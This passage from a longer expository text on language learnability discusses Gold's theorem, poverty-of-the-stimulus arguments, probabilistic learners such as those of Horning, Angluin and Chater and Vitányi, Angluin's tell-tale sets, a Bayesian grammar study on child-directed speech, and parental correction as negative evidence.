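Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff objected that Gold's learner receives only strings of words, with no social setting or tone of voice. Johnson answers that a "sentence" in Gold's model can be any finite sequence of symbols, including symbols that describe the meaning, the tone and the situation, and that the theorem still holds.

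That answer is correct, but adding information to the sentences changes the languages, so someone would have to show that the new class still contains an endless chain and its union. For example, if every sentence of a language came with a mark that no other language used, a single sentence would identify that language.

### What nativists keep without Gold

Neither the logical problem nor the case from specific constructions depends on Gold's theorem. The logical problem arises as soon as a child guesses too large a language and nobody corrects her. As an example of a specific construction, *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick et al., 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, discusses the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" English speakers understand it as asking whether eagles that fly can eat. They never take it to ask whether eagles that can fly do eat, although that would be a sensible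 question.

Similarly, in "Darcy is easy to please," other people please Darcy, while in "Darcy is eager to please," he pleases them. Someone who knew only which strings are English sentences would not know any of this. Berwick and colleagues want to explain how children learn which meanings a string can and cannot have, and a theorem about sets of strings doesn't settle that.

Other examples involve natural errors. In Spanish, "Juan hizo arreglar el carro a Maria" means that Juan had Maria fix the car. By analogy, "Juan hizo afeitar a Pedro a Maria" ought to mean that Juan had Maria shave Pedro, but Spanish speakers reject it and use a different construction. Laurence and Margolis also cite the psychologist Karin Stromswold, who examined 66,000 utterances with auxiliary verbs from fourteen children. She found none of the errors that would show children confusing auxiliaries with ordinary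 verbs, such as "Does she could go?"

Arguments of this type can succeed. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dyer and Dickinson let inexperienced honeybees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first heavily overcast morning, the bees still found the food. Back at the hive, they danced to tell other bees, correctly, to fly away from the hidden sun, although they had flown toward the sun on every earlier trip to the food. Their limited experience gave no grounds for this, so the bees must have contributed something themselves.

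Dyer and Dickinson could control what the bees saw, but nobody can control a child's whole experience of language, so nativists have to show what children do not hear. Pullum and Scholz think linguists have not yet shown this. They don't claim that nativism is false, and they accept that someone might still prove that children could not learn language from experience alone.

### What children's success rules out

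Nativists and their critics both rely on the fact that children learn language. Scholz presents the puzzle as a contradiction between this fact and five assumptions. The assumptions are that children learn by testing hypotheses, that they receive a text, that success means identification in the limit, that they learn a grammar that generates exactly the target language, and that the class of human languages is superfinite. If all five are true, Gold's theorem implies that children cannot learn language. Since they do learn it, at least one of the assumptions is false.

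Linguists disagree about which premise to reject. Proponents of the principles and parameters approach, who think children choose among a small number of innate settings, deny that children test hypotheses. Researchers who study statistical learning deny that the input is merely a text. Scholz and Pullum deny that children learn a grammar that exactly generates the target language.

These answers can overlap. A child who chooses among innate settings still guesses a language from sentences, so she counts as a learner in Gold's sense. If there are finitely many settings, they allow only finitely many languages, and the theorem doesn't apply to her because no finite class contains an endless chain. Giving this answer therefore also means denying that the class of human languages is superfinite.

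Because children succeed, the assumptions can't all be true, but their success doesn't show which one is false. We also observe only that children acquire a language, not that they identify it exactly, as Gold's standard requires. Pinker thought it unlikely that a child ever duplicates the language of her community exactly. If he is right, the false assumption may be that children meet Gold's standard. In that case, their success is no evidence about whether human languages form a narrow class.

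## Check whether the data must be the worst possible: learning from random sentences

Gold's standard requires a learner to succeed on every text, including one arranged to mislead it. Parents don't plan their sentences to defeat a child's learning strategy. It is therefore worth checking whether an impossibility proof lets an adversary choose the data, and whether its conclusion still holds when the data aren't chosen to mislead the learner.

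### The adversary in Gold's proof

In the proof on strings of *a*'s, the number of times the text repeats each string depends on the learner's guesses. A text that misleads an impatient learner may be easy for a patient one, so the adversary must know the learner's strategy to construct the text.

The adversary hinders the learner mainly by delaying important sentences. Clark and Lappin (2013) point out in *Complexity in Language Acquisition* that the adversary can delay such a sentence for as long as he likes, so the learner can't treat its absence as evidence.

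*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) gives the extreme case of a learner who has heard ten million words, all of which fit a very simple grammar. Gold's learner still has to allow for a language in which any words in any order make a sentence, even though it would seem safe to reject that hypothesis. The same ten million words could also begin a text for that language. Similarly, Gold's standard covers a text in which "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion uses of "went". English speakers are sure that "goed" is wrong after hearing "went" countless times and never "goed".

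If the sentences are random, a text like that is still possible, but it is extremely improbable.

### How quickly absence becomes evidence

Suppose a child is choosing between two languages. The larger one contains everything in the smaller one plus an extra construction, which appears in 1% of its sentences. The other sentences occur in the same relative proportions in both languages, and each sentence the child hears is an independent random draw.

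If the larger language is correct, the probability that *n* sentences all lack the construction is 0.99ⁿ. If the smaller one is correct, the probability is 1. Suppose also that the child has a strong prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data, and that it favours the larger language by 1,000 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies these odds by 0.99 for every sentence that lacks the construction:

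| Sentences heard, all without the construction | Probability of this if the larger language is correct | Odds after combining with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 for the larger |
| 100 | 0.37 | 366 to 1 for the larger |
| 500 | 0.007 | 6.6 to 1 for the larger |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23 to 1 for the smaller |

The child begins to favour the smaller language at the 688th sentence. If her prior had favoured the larger language by a million to 1, she would have needed 1,375 sentences, only about twice as many. She avoids the logical problem of language acquisition without anyone correcting her.

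The calculation depends heavily on the 1%. If an allowed construction appeared in only one sentence in ten million, a child who heard the 4.28 million sentences in Morgan's estimate would have a 65% chance of never hearing it. She could then conclude very little from its absence, just as a random test of an AI system can easily miss a rare failure. The child also has to know roughly how common the construction would be if it were allowed.

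### From two languages to the whole chain

A class of two languages can be learned despite Gold's theorem, which applies to the endless chain together with its union L∞. Random sentences therefore need to help with the chain and its union too.

Suppose speakers of L∞ say *a* half the time, *aa* a quarter of the time, and in general *a*ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The learner with the 1,000-sentence rule still fails. Once the longest string so far has twenty *a*'s, a longer one turns up only about once in a million sentences, so the learner keeps abandoning L∞ and coming back to it.

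A better learner becomes more patient as the next string becomes rarer. If the longest string in the first *n* sentences is *a*ᵐ, it calculates the probability that speakers of L∞ would not yet have said *a*ᵐ⁺¹:

(1 − 1/2ᵐ⁺¹)ⁿ

It guesses Lₘ if this probability is below 1/*n*², and L∞ otherwise. When the target is some Lₘ, its longest string eventually appears, the calculated probability then falls below 1/*n*² and stays there, and the learner settles on Lₘ. When the target is L∞, the learner sometimes guesses too small a language, but the expected number of these mistakes over an endless text is finite, so with probability 1 it eventually stops making them and stays with L∞.

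This learner identifies every language in the chain, and their union, with probability 1. Gold's theorem still holds because the learner fails on some texts, but a random source produces such a text with probability 0.

Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They assume independent draws from a fixed distribution that depends on the language. Their learner can succeed with probability 1 on any family of recursive languages (those with a membership test that always gives an answer) if it has a suitable list of the languages and can calculate a minimum probability for each string in each language. In our example, the minimum for *a*ⁿ in L∞ is 1/2ⁿ.

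### Horning's grammars with probabilities

The best-known result about random sentences appeared only two years after Gold's, in Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). Horning worked with stochastic context-free grammars, which attach a probability to each rule. Such a grammar determines which sentences are possible and how often each should appear.

Horning's learner gives simpler grammars a higher prior probability. It multiplies each grammar's prior by the probability of the observed sentences under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the highest product. A grammar that generates every string is simple, but it spreads its probability so widely that any particular sample is improbable. A grammar that only lists the sample fits it well, but is so complex that its prior is low.

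Horning illustrated this with ten strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, including *bb*, *aba* and *bbaba*. They have 32 letters in total, and each string has an even number of *a*'s. One candidate grammar generates all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, and another generates only those with an even number of *a*'s. The first is simpler, and Horning's prior makes it 256 times as probable as the second. But the first grammar has four options at each step, while the second has three. If a grammar's options are equally likely, the sample has probability (1/4)³² under the first grammar and (1/3)³² under the second, which is about 10,000 times greater. Combining this with the prior makes the second grammar about 40 times as probable as the first, even though the learner was never told that a string was wrong.

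He proved that the probability of guessing the right grammar approaches 1 as the sample grows. (If several grammars give every sentence the same probability, the right one is whichever has the highest prior.) The proof divides the other grammars into two groups. All but finitely many have priors so small that, at any given sample size, it is unlikely that any of them has a higher posterior than the right grammar. Each of the rest gives some sentences the wrong probability, and the chance that its posterior matches or exceeds the right grammar's shrinks exponentially as the data accumulate.

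The result holds for any prior that gives the right grammar some probability. A bad prior can delay learning but not prevent it, although a long delay would matter to a child. Researchers have since tested particular priors on speech to children.

Horning called the assumption that sentences are independent draws from one distribution "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly held for one of his intended applications, photographs of particle tracks in bubble chambers, but he knew that it failed elsewhere. In conversation, for example, one sentence affects the next. He also considered only unambiguous grammars, which excludes any realistic grammar of English.

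He called computation the procedure's "Achilles' heel", because the number of candidate grammars grows so fast that his program could find only very small ones. He thought that the sample needed to favour the correct grammar of the programming language ALGOL 60 would be "staggering", and he doubted that anyone had ever worked out that grammar from programs alone. Natural languages are more complex still, so he suggested that children manage to learn them because they first meet a simple part of the language.

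### Angluin and the choice of distribution

Dana Angluin extended Horning's result beyond context-free languages in a 1988 report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*. She required only that a program can calculate the probability of any string to within any chosen margin of error. If the data are random draws from the target's own distribution, a learner can identify any language in this very large class. It does so by working through a list of candidates, so it is also far too slow to be practical. This account follows Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*.

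She also proved that random sentences give no advantage if the learner must succeed whatever the distribution, including distributions that no program can calculate. In that case, any class that a learner can identify with a probability above 2/3 is one that some learner can identify on every text.

For example, in the chain, an adversary who knows the learner can make *aa* so much rarer than *a* that the learner will probably guess L₁ before *aa* appears. The adversary can then make *aaa* so rare that the learner will probably guess L₂ before it appears, and so on. The sentences are independent random draws, but they mislead the learner much as Gold's text did. The patient learner avoids this only because it knows in advance that speakers of L∞ say *a*ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ.

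Horning and Angluin got a different answer from Gold because they restricted the data. Gold's theorem covers statistical learners too, so, as Heinz shows, people are wrong when they summarize this work, as they often do, by claiming that statistical learners can do what Gold's learners can't. Requiring the text to be both random and generated by a computable rule is enough of a restriction if each language comes with a distribution that the learner can calculate. Angluin proved that randomness alone isn't enough, and neither is a computable rule alone.

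Heinz draws the same lesson from another standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner gets labelled examples of sentences and non-sentences, and only has to be nearly right, with high probability. But it must succeed under every distribution, and not even the class of all finite languages is learnable. A theorem about AI that assumes random data can likewise be a worst-case theorem if it requires a method to work for every distribution.

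### Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner

Chater and Vitányi removed the independence assumption that Horning and Angluin both needed. They suppose that a computer generates everything the learner hears, using coin flips for whatever is random. Its next output can depend on everything before it, so the source can represent a conversation or a whole book. They call the resulting probability distribution μ.

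The learner doesn't know μ. It predicts what comes next by using a universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff had introduced in the 1960s. Imagine typing random bits into a general-purpose computer. The universal prior λ(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with *x*. Leaving aside a technicality about double counting, it is

λ(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

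You are much more likely to type a short program by chance than a long one, so λ gives higher probability to data with a simple explanation. It also gives some weight to every source that a computer could simulate.

Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer behave like the true source. One way to produce *x* is to type that program by chance, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and then to type bits that lead the source to produce *x*. Therefore

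λ(*x*) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(*x*).

However long the data are, the learner never underestimates their probability by more than this fixed factor. Every systematic error in prediction uses up part of the factor, so the total error must be limited. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where sⱼ is the expected squared difference between the learner's probability and the true probability that the *j*th bit is 0. If K(μ) is a million bits, the total is at most about 347,000. That would allow the learner to be wrong by 0.1 on about 35 million bits, but not forever.

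Chater and Vitányi used this to limit overgeneralization. Suppose the learner gives 20% of its probability to next words that the grammar forbids. That leaves only 80% for the words that can occur, so it must underestimate some of them. On average it loses at least log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, bits per word, and it can lose only K(μ) bits in total. The probability it gives to ungrammatical words therefore adds up to a finite amount, even over an infinite corpus. They state the limit as K(μ)/ln 2, although their derivation gives the tighter K(μ) × ln 2.

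They also checked that the learner doesn't achieve this by being too cautious. It never treats a possible word as impossible, and the expected number of times it badly underestimates the next word's probability is also finite.

Chater and Vitányi used these results to challenge a textbook by Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin. English speakers accept "Who do you think will win?" but reject "Who do you think that will win?" The textbook argued that a constraint like this must be innate because it rules sentences out, and only negative evidence could teach it. Chater and Vitányi reply that a learner who never mastered the constraint would keep expecting the forbidden continuation, so the learner's errors would add up without limit, which the theorem makes impossible.

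### The price of an ideal learner

No computer can run this learner, because no program can calculate λ exactly. A program can approximate λ, but Chater and Vitányi leave open how well a learner using an approximation would do.

This also makes it harder to tell where the learner's success comes from. Heinz calls dropping the independence assumption a real advance, but notes that uncomputable learners are unusually powerful even without probabilities. If computable rules generate the texts, such a learner can identify every language whose sentences a program can list, which no computable learner can do.

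The sample sizes are no more realistic. K(μ) covers everything that affects what people say, including their knowledge of the world, so it may be enormous. If it were a million bits, the tighter limit would allow the learner to assign an average of 69% of its probability to ungrammatical words over the first million words. Over a hundred million words, the average would have to be below 0.7%. The theorem also assumes that speakers never make grammatical mistakes.

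Chater and Vitányi were answering the claim that no amount of positive evidence is enough to learn a language, and their result about unlimited data refutes it. They say plainly that they have not shown that children can learn language from such evidence. Clark and Lappin conclude that ordinary sentences contain enough information to learn a grammar, and that the real difficulty is the amount of computation needed to extract it.

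### How nativists reply

Chomsky had rejected learning by pure induction before any of these results existed. In a 1963 passage that Horning placed at the head of a chapter, he wrote that anyone who expected it to work had failed to grasp "the magnitude of the problem". The same year, he and George Miller argued that a child couldn't learn the values of more parameters than there are seconds in childhood. Horning, Angluin, and Chater and Vitányi don't answer this objection, because none of them shows that a realistic sample is enough. But Gold's theorem doesn't support it, because the objection is about limited time and data, and Gold's learners have unlimited amounts of both.

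Robert Berwick has questioned whether probability is the right notion. Powers, who strongly opposes him, reports in *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) a dispute over experiments in which simple statistical models partly predicted how acceptable people found sentences. Berwick and colleagues repeated the comparison with textbook examples and with all 120 orderings of Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but which nobody would normally say. They found a weaker correlation and doubted that it justified treating acceptability as a matter of probability. Powers answers that short, artificial examples are a poor test of models meant for real sentences. The experiment bears on whether a learner that predicts speech well has learned what linguists mean by a grammar, but it doesn't affect Chater and Vitányi's theorem.

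Heinz adds that he knows of virtually no evidence that everything a child hears must come from a fixed, computable process, and that he doesn't see how anyone could test whether the universe guarantees this. But even if the assumption isn't exactly true, it could still describe a child's experience better than a text written by an adversary does.

Heinz's other concern is that the ideal learner may learn too much. Imagine a language in which adjectives come after the noun if there is an even number of them and before it if the number is odd. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can follow this rule, and Chater and Vitányi's learner would learn it given enough examples. Heinz thinks that children never would, however many examples they heard, because they don't consider rules of that kind.

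A defender of the ideal learner could reply that childhood is too short for children to give up the simpler idea that adjectives can go on either side. Heinz suggests choosing between these explanations by working out how many examples the ideal learner would need. If the ideal learner needed only a few thousand examples and children still failed after hearing that many, the children would have to be using some further restriction. That restriction might be specific to language or a general difficulty with counting.

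## Check what the learner may assume in advance: restricted classes and priors

A proof that no learner can handle a whole class of problems matters only for a learner that faces the whole class. Gold's theorem covers superfinite classes, which include every finite language, even one with only three sentences. No community speaks a language that small, so children may face a narrower class, as Gold suggested. This answer still requires showing that a learner could identify any language in the narrower class, which Angluin's 1980 condition can be used to check.

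### Angluin's tell-tale sets

Here, one language is smaller than another if the second contains all of the first's sentences and at least one more. A tell-tale for a language is a finite set of its sentences such that no smaller language in the class contains all of them. Once these sentences have all appeared, a learner can guess the language without the risk that the target is a smaller one.

Angluin proved that a class is identifiable from text only if every language in it has a tell-tale. If the learner must be a computer program, there must also be a program that lists the members of each tell-tale, although it need not signal when a list is complete.

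In the chain from Gold's proof, the single string *a*ⁿ is a tell-tale for Lₙ, because no smaller language in the chain contains it. The chain alone therefore meets the condition. Adding L∞ makes the class fail, because L∞ has no tell-tale. Any finite set of its strings has a longest member, *a*ᵐ, and Lₘ contains the whole set but is smaller than L∞.

Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, explain why the condition is necessary. If a learner identifies a language L, some finite run of sentences from L must make it guess L and keep that guess whatever other sentences of L follow. Otherwise we could build a text for L on which it never settled. Suppose the class also included a proper subset of L that contained every sentence in the run. A text for this smaller language could begin with the run, and the learner would keep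 guessing L, so it would fail to identify the smaller language. The class therefore can't include such a subset, which means the sentences in the run are a tell-tale for L.

Conversely, a learner that has the tell-tales can go through a list of the languages and guess the first one that contains every sentence seen so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared.

Angluin's condition also rules out classes that Gold's theorem doesn't cover. One such class consists of L∞ and the languages that each contain every string of *a*'s except one. Without L∞, no language in the class contains another, so any single sentence is a tell-tale, and a learner can succeed by guessing that the missing string is the shortest one it hasn't seen. With L∞ included, the class is unlearnable. Any finite set of strings leaves some string out, and the language that lacks only that string contains the whole set, so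 L∞ again has no tell-tale, although the class contains no finite languages and no endless chain. A problem can therefore be unsolvable even if a particular impossibility proof doesn't cover it.

### Learnable classes can be large

Angluin also studied languages that people can describe with simple patterns of letters, in which any part may repeat one or more times. For example, one pattern stands for an *a* followed by one or more *b*'s. There are infinitely many of these languages, but any given string belongs to only finitely many of them, which is enough to make the class learnable. If the repeated parts may also be absent, so that "one or more" becomes "zero or more", the class is no longer learnable. (With only one letter in the alphabet, it is learnable either way.)

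A learnable class can also include some languages from each of several levels in Gold's table and leave out others. Heinz mentions learners designed by Ryo Yoshinaka that need only a few examples to learn the context-free language *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, or the context-sensitive language *abc*, *aabbcc*, *aaabbbccc* and so on. These learners can never learn the finite language that contains just those few examples. Heinz thinks people generalize in much the same way. If you point to two birds and call them "warbler-barblers", nobody assumes they are the only two that have ever existed.

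Human languages could likewise form a learnable class that includes English and excludes most regular languages.

### Hard limits on what a learner considers

In Chomsky's theory, children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints that every human language obeys. Some versions treat these constraints as a hard limit, so children cannot consider a language that violates them. In 1980 Chomsky suggested that children represent grammatical rules in a notation that cannot express "leftmost". A child with this notation could not formulate the first-auxiliary rule, so she would need no evidence against it.

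Linguists also find that languages vary less than they could. German requires the verb to come second among the main parts of a sentence, but Heinz reports that no language requires the verb phrase to come third or in any later fixed position, even though a machine with a fixed amount of memory could follow such a rule. This suggests that human languages are a small subset of the possible ones, but it doesn't establish whether universal grammar or something else limits them.

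The principles and parameters approach goes further and makes the class finite. A parameter is a choice such as whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Thirty yes-or-no parameters would allow at most 2³⁰ languages, or about a billion.

Every finite class meets Angluin's condition. We can build a tell-tale for any of its languages by choosing, for each smaller language in the class, a sentence that the smaller one lacks. There are finitely many smaller languages, so the tell-tale is finite. But a finite class can be too large to search. A child who tested one of the billion languages every second would need 34 years to test them all, so the parameters must also help her find the right settings quickly.

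Another kind of limit is on the order of a learner's guesses. The subset principle, proposed by Robert Berwick, Kenneth Wexler and others, requires the learner to guess the smallest language that fits the data. A learner that always managed this would never guess too large a language, and so would avoid the logical problem of language acquisition.

The principle works on the chain alone, but it makes Cautious Connie fail on L∞. It doesn't help with the languages that each lack one string, because none of them contains another. Steffen Lange and Thomas Zeugmann also found a class that a computer can learn only by sometimes guessing too large a language. For each program, the class contains an infinite language. If the program eventually stops, the class also contains finite parts of that language, up to a size that depends on how long the program ran. A learner can guess the infinite language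 while running the program, and switch to the smallest finite part that fits if the program stops. A learner that never guessed too large a language would have to determine that the program runs forever before guessing the infinite language, so it could solve the halting problem.

### Must the learner know its own limits?

Gold wrote that saying the class of possible languages is small is equivalent to saying the child starts out with more information. Clark and Lappin argue that this confuses the languages a learner can guess with those it can learn.

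They give the example of a learner that only memorizes sentences. It can guess any finite language, but with just 1,000 examples it can't learn a language of a million sentences. The class it can learn is thus much smaller than the class it can guess, even though the learner contains no description of the smaller class. The limit comes from how the learner works and how much data it gets.

An algorithm by Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud assumes that if two strings can replace each other in one sentence, they can do so in every sentence. From "the man died", "the man who is hungry died" and "the man is hungry", it infers that "the man who is hungry is hungry" is also a sentence. It can learn any context-free language for which this assumption is true. But no program can decide, for every context-free grammar, whether its language satisfies the assumption, so the algorithm can't work by checking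 whether each guess belongs to the class.

Berwick and colleagues point out that English is not such a language. Given "eagles eat" and "eagles eat apples", the algorithm would treat "eat" and "eat apples" as interchangeable and accept "eagles eat apples apples". Their objection shows that children don't learn English with this algorithm. Clark and Lappin's distinction still holds, because it requires only an example of a learner that has limits it doesn't represent.

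Clark and Lappin think researchers should study the learner directly and ask which grammars it could construct with a realistic amount of computation. According to them, nearly all efficient algorithms for learning grammars build them from observable features of the language, such as which strings can replace each other. They think this supports the view that children learn mainly from the data. It is weaker evidence about children than about current algorithms, since children might use a method nobody has thought of.

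### Soft preferences

A prior, such as the universal prior, can favour some languages without ruling out the rest.

Suppose speakers of L₅ use its five sentences equally often, and speakers of L₁₀ use its ten sentences equally often. Any sentence in both languages is twice as probable under L₅. After ten such sentences, the evidence favours L₅ by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, enough to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 for L₁₀.

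*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2010) points out that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner therefore behaves like one that follows the subset principle. With little data, the two can differ. In the chain, a learner that follows the subset principle must guess L₁ after hearing only *a*, but a Bayesian learner can guess a larger language if its prior favours that language strongly enough.

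A hard limit on which languages the learner considers can remove enough of them that Gold's theorem no longer applies. A soft preference rules out no languages, so the theorem still applies, and the learner can succeed only if the data are not the worst possible. The preference also has to suit the problem. Preferring simplicity, for example, works well for some grammars but is a poor guide to human values.

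### A test on speech to one child

Perfors and colleagues tested whether a learner needs an innate preference for hierarchical grammars, which build sentences from phrases nested inside other phrases. Chomsky's main-clause rule depends on this structure. Their learner could represent both hierarchical and linear grammars and started with no preference for either.

Their data came from recordings of adults talking to a boy called Adam between the ages of two and five. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, and removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complex types. This left 21,671 sentences but only 2,336 sentence types, because many sentences had the same sequence of categories.

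They used context-free grammars as the hierarchical candidates. The linear candidates included three regular grammars, a list of every sentence type in the data, and a grammar that lets any category follow any other. Like Horning, they multiplied each grammar's prior by the probability it gives to the data. Their prior is higher for grammars that take fewer and less specific choices to write down. The main analysis counted each sentence type once, however often adults had said it.

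The table gives natural logarithms of the probabilities for some of the grammars they designed by hand, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Number of rules | Simplicity | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all sentence types | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Best regular grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best context-free grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |
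| Any category after any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |

As in Horning's method, the list loses because it is too complex, and the grammar that allows any order loses because it fits the data badly. The best context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the best regular one, but it is so much simpler that it is more than 10⁴³ times as probable. It is simpler because it can describe a noun phrase once and use it as a subject, as an object or after a preposition, while a regular grammar often needs separate rules for each position.

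The winner depended on the amount of data. The list won with only the 8 most common sentence types, the grammar that allows any order won with 37 or 67 types, and a context-free grammar won with 268 types and with every larger set. When the researchers divided the data by Adam's age instead, a context-free grammar won even on the first hour of recording, when he was two years and three months old. They don't conclude that a child could learn this in an hour, since she would first have to know the categories of words and be able to analyse fairly complex sentences.

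The context-free grammars also handled Chomsky's example correctly. The data included sentences of the same form as "Eagles that are alive can fly", but no questions like "Can eagles that are alive fly?" The context-free grammars still generate that question, but not the ungrammatical "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars generate neither. A learner can therefore get a construction right without hearing it, because the rules that best explain other sentences also cover it.

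The result depended heavily on how the researchers counted repeated sentences. When they counted every repetition separately, the regular grammars won easily. They then added a memory to the model, so that a speaker could either build a sentence from the grammar or repeat a stored one. A context-free grammar won again, but the researchers had searched only some of the ways to divide sentences between grammar and memory. If children treat every repeated sentence as fresh evidence about grammar, the main result may not apply to them.

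### What the learner had to choose from

The learner chose among grammars researchers had given it. Perfors and colleagues designed the context-free grammars themselves because no available method could reliably find the best one. They argue that this doesn't undermine the comparison, because a better context-free grammar would only increase the lead over the regular ones. A better regular grammar could overturn the result, so they searched for one by modifying their own grammars and by using an automatic method that started from scratch. Neither search found a regular grammar that beat the best context-free grammar on the full data, though one could still exist.

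Berwick and colleagues agree that regular grammars can't describe human languages adequately. Their main objection is that learning that sentences have nested phrases is different from learning that grammatical rules depend on those phrases. A child could know that "the dog that is in the corner" is a phrase and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary.

None of the candidate grammars contained rules for turning statements into questions, so the learner never had to choose between the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. Berwick and colleagues suggest adding each kind of rule to both regular and context-free grammars and comparing all four combinations. They don't predict which combination would do best. Rules for forming questions can make a grammar much shorter, but they can also make it generate many sentences that nobody says.

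Perfors and colleagues said they were not trying to explain how children learn any particular rule, and were unsure whether people's knowledge of grammar includes rules that move words. Their result is still evidence against the claim that a learner must be born preferring hierarchical grammars. It doesn't show how a child would come up with candidate grammars or search through them, and the child might need innate help with either.

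### Where the two sides still disagree

Both sides accept that a learner needs some inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. Heinz describes a consensus that practical learning requires a restricted, structured set of hypotheses. Even neural networks have biases, although nobody writes them down as a list of permitted grammars.

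The disagreement is about whether the necessary bias is specific to language and, separately, whether it is innate. A limit on memory could be innate without being specific to language. Knowledge that sentences have nested phrases is specific to language, but a child might learn it. Perfors and colleagues found that their learner needed less data to settle on hierarchical grammars as a type than to find all the rules of the best one. If children are similar, they could learn the general principle early and then use it to learn particular rules, much as if they had been born with it.

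To show that a bias is innate, a nativist must therefore show that children couldn't have learned it before they needed it. Gold's theorem supports neither that claim nor the claim that the bias is specific to language.

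## Check what evidence the proof leaves out: corrections, meaning and rare sentences

Gold found that far larger classes of languages are learnable from an informant than from a text, so anyone applying his results to children has to ask whether children get information that a text leaves out.

As Scholz points out, Gold's informant eventually supplies every fact about what is not in the language. No child gets that much information, but a learner may need much less. Suppose a child facing the chain and its union guesses L∞ and says longer and longer strings, and her parents object when she says one that isn't in their language. If they never object, she keeps her guess. If they reject a string of nine *a*'s, only L₁ to L₈ are left, and she can guess the smallest one that fits what she has heard. She identifies every language in the class with at most one correction, provided her parents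 never reject a correct string.

### Corrections from parents

Brown and Hanlon found that parents' explicit approval and disapproval did not depend on whether a child's sentence was grammatical, but parents might still react to errors in other ways.

Children may also ignore explicit corrections. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, repeats an exchange that McNeill reported in 1966. A child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother replies that the right way to say it is "Nobody likes me". After eight rounds, she asks the child to listen carefully, and the child answers, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me," adding the *s* but keeping the double negative.

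Researchers then looked for subtler signs of correction. Parents often respond to a mistake by rephrasing the sentence correctly. In 1988, Bohannon and Stanowicz argued that if these replies work as corrections, many of the proposed innate constraints are unnecessary. Critics answered that even if parents reply differently to mistakes than to correct sentences, this doesn't show that children can use the difference.

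Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, tried to work out how children would use their parents' replies to learn which sentences are ungrammatical. He called these replies noisy feedback, because parents give the same kinds of reply to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, only at different rates. If parents ask "What?" after 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 10% of her grammatical ones, each "What?" doubles the odds that the sentence was ungrammatical, and each time they don't ask lowers those odds by a ninth. She would typically have to say the same ungrammatical sentence about 67 times before the replies favoured "ungrammatical" by 20 to 1. Marcus himself estimated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain.

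A child would need to repeat each sentence fewer times if she could pool the replies to different sentences that break the same rule, such as "Nobody don't like me" and "I don't want nothing." But a reply like "What?" doesn't show her which part of the sentence was wrong, so she wouldn't know which replies to pool.

Marcus also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, and that some of the apparent feedback may come from the way researchers classify replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when they repeat a child's sentence exactly, that sentence was nearly always grammatical too. Exact repetition would therefore look like a sign of approval even if parents paid no attention to grammar.

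He concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. But these mechanisms needn't be specific to language, and they could include inference from absence, which Ramscar (2013) considers a rich source of information.

Ten years later, Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French. The study looked at reformulations, in which an adult checks what a child meant by saying it in the conventional way. Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax at similar rates, and did so more often with younger children, who made more errors.

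Marcus's point about classification doesn't explain this, because parents who echoed a fixed share of what their children said, always in correct English, would reformulate errors and repeat correct sentences at the same rate.

Unlike "What?", a reformulation also shows the child where the error is. Chouinard and Clark found that children often repeated the corrected words in their next turn, or began it with "yeah" or "uh-huh", and that they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. They concluded that reformulations are an important source of information about errors. These reactions show that children notice reformulations, but in McNeill's example a child repeats part of a correction and misses the rest. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis had also objected in 1995 that a child may hear the adult's version as another way to say the same thing.

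If Chouinard and Clark are right, the premise that children get no negative evidence is false for at least the five children they studied. That doesn't show that children need negative evidence. If some children learn to speak normally with hardly any correction, something else must explain their success.

### Meaning, context and intonation

Gold's text is a list of sentences, so it doesn't record what the child said or what anyone meant. When a child says "Nobody don't like me" and hears "Nobody likes you?", the reply can correct her only because it comes just after her own sentence and she knows what she meant. A text for English would contain "Nobody likes you?" anyway, but only as one more English sentence.

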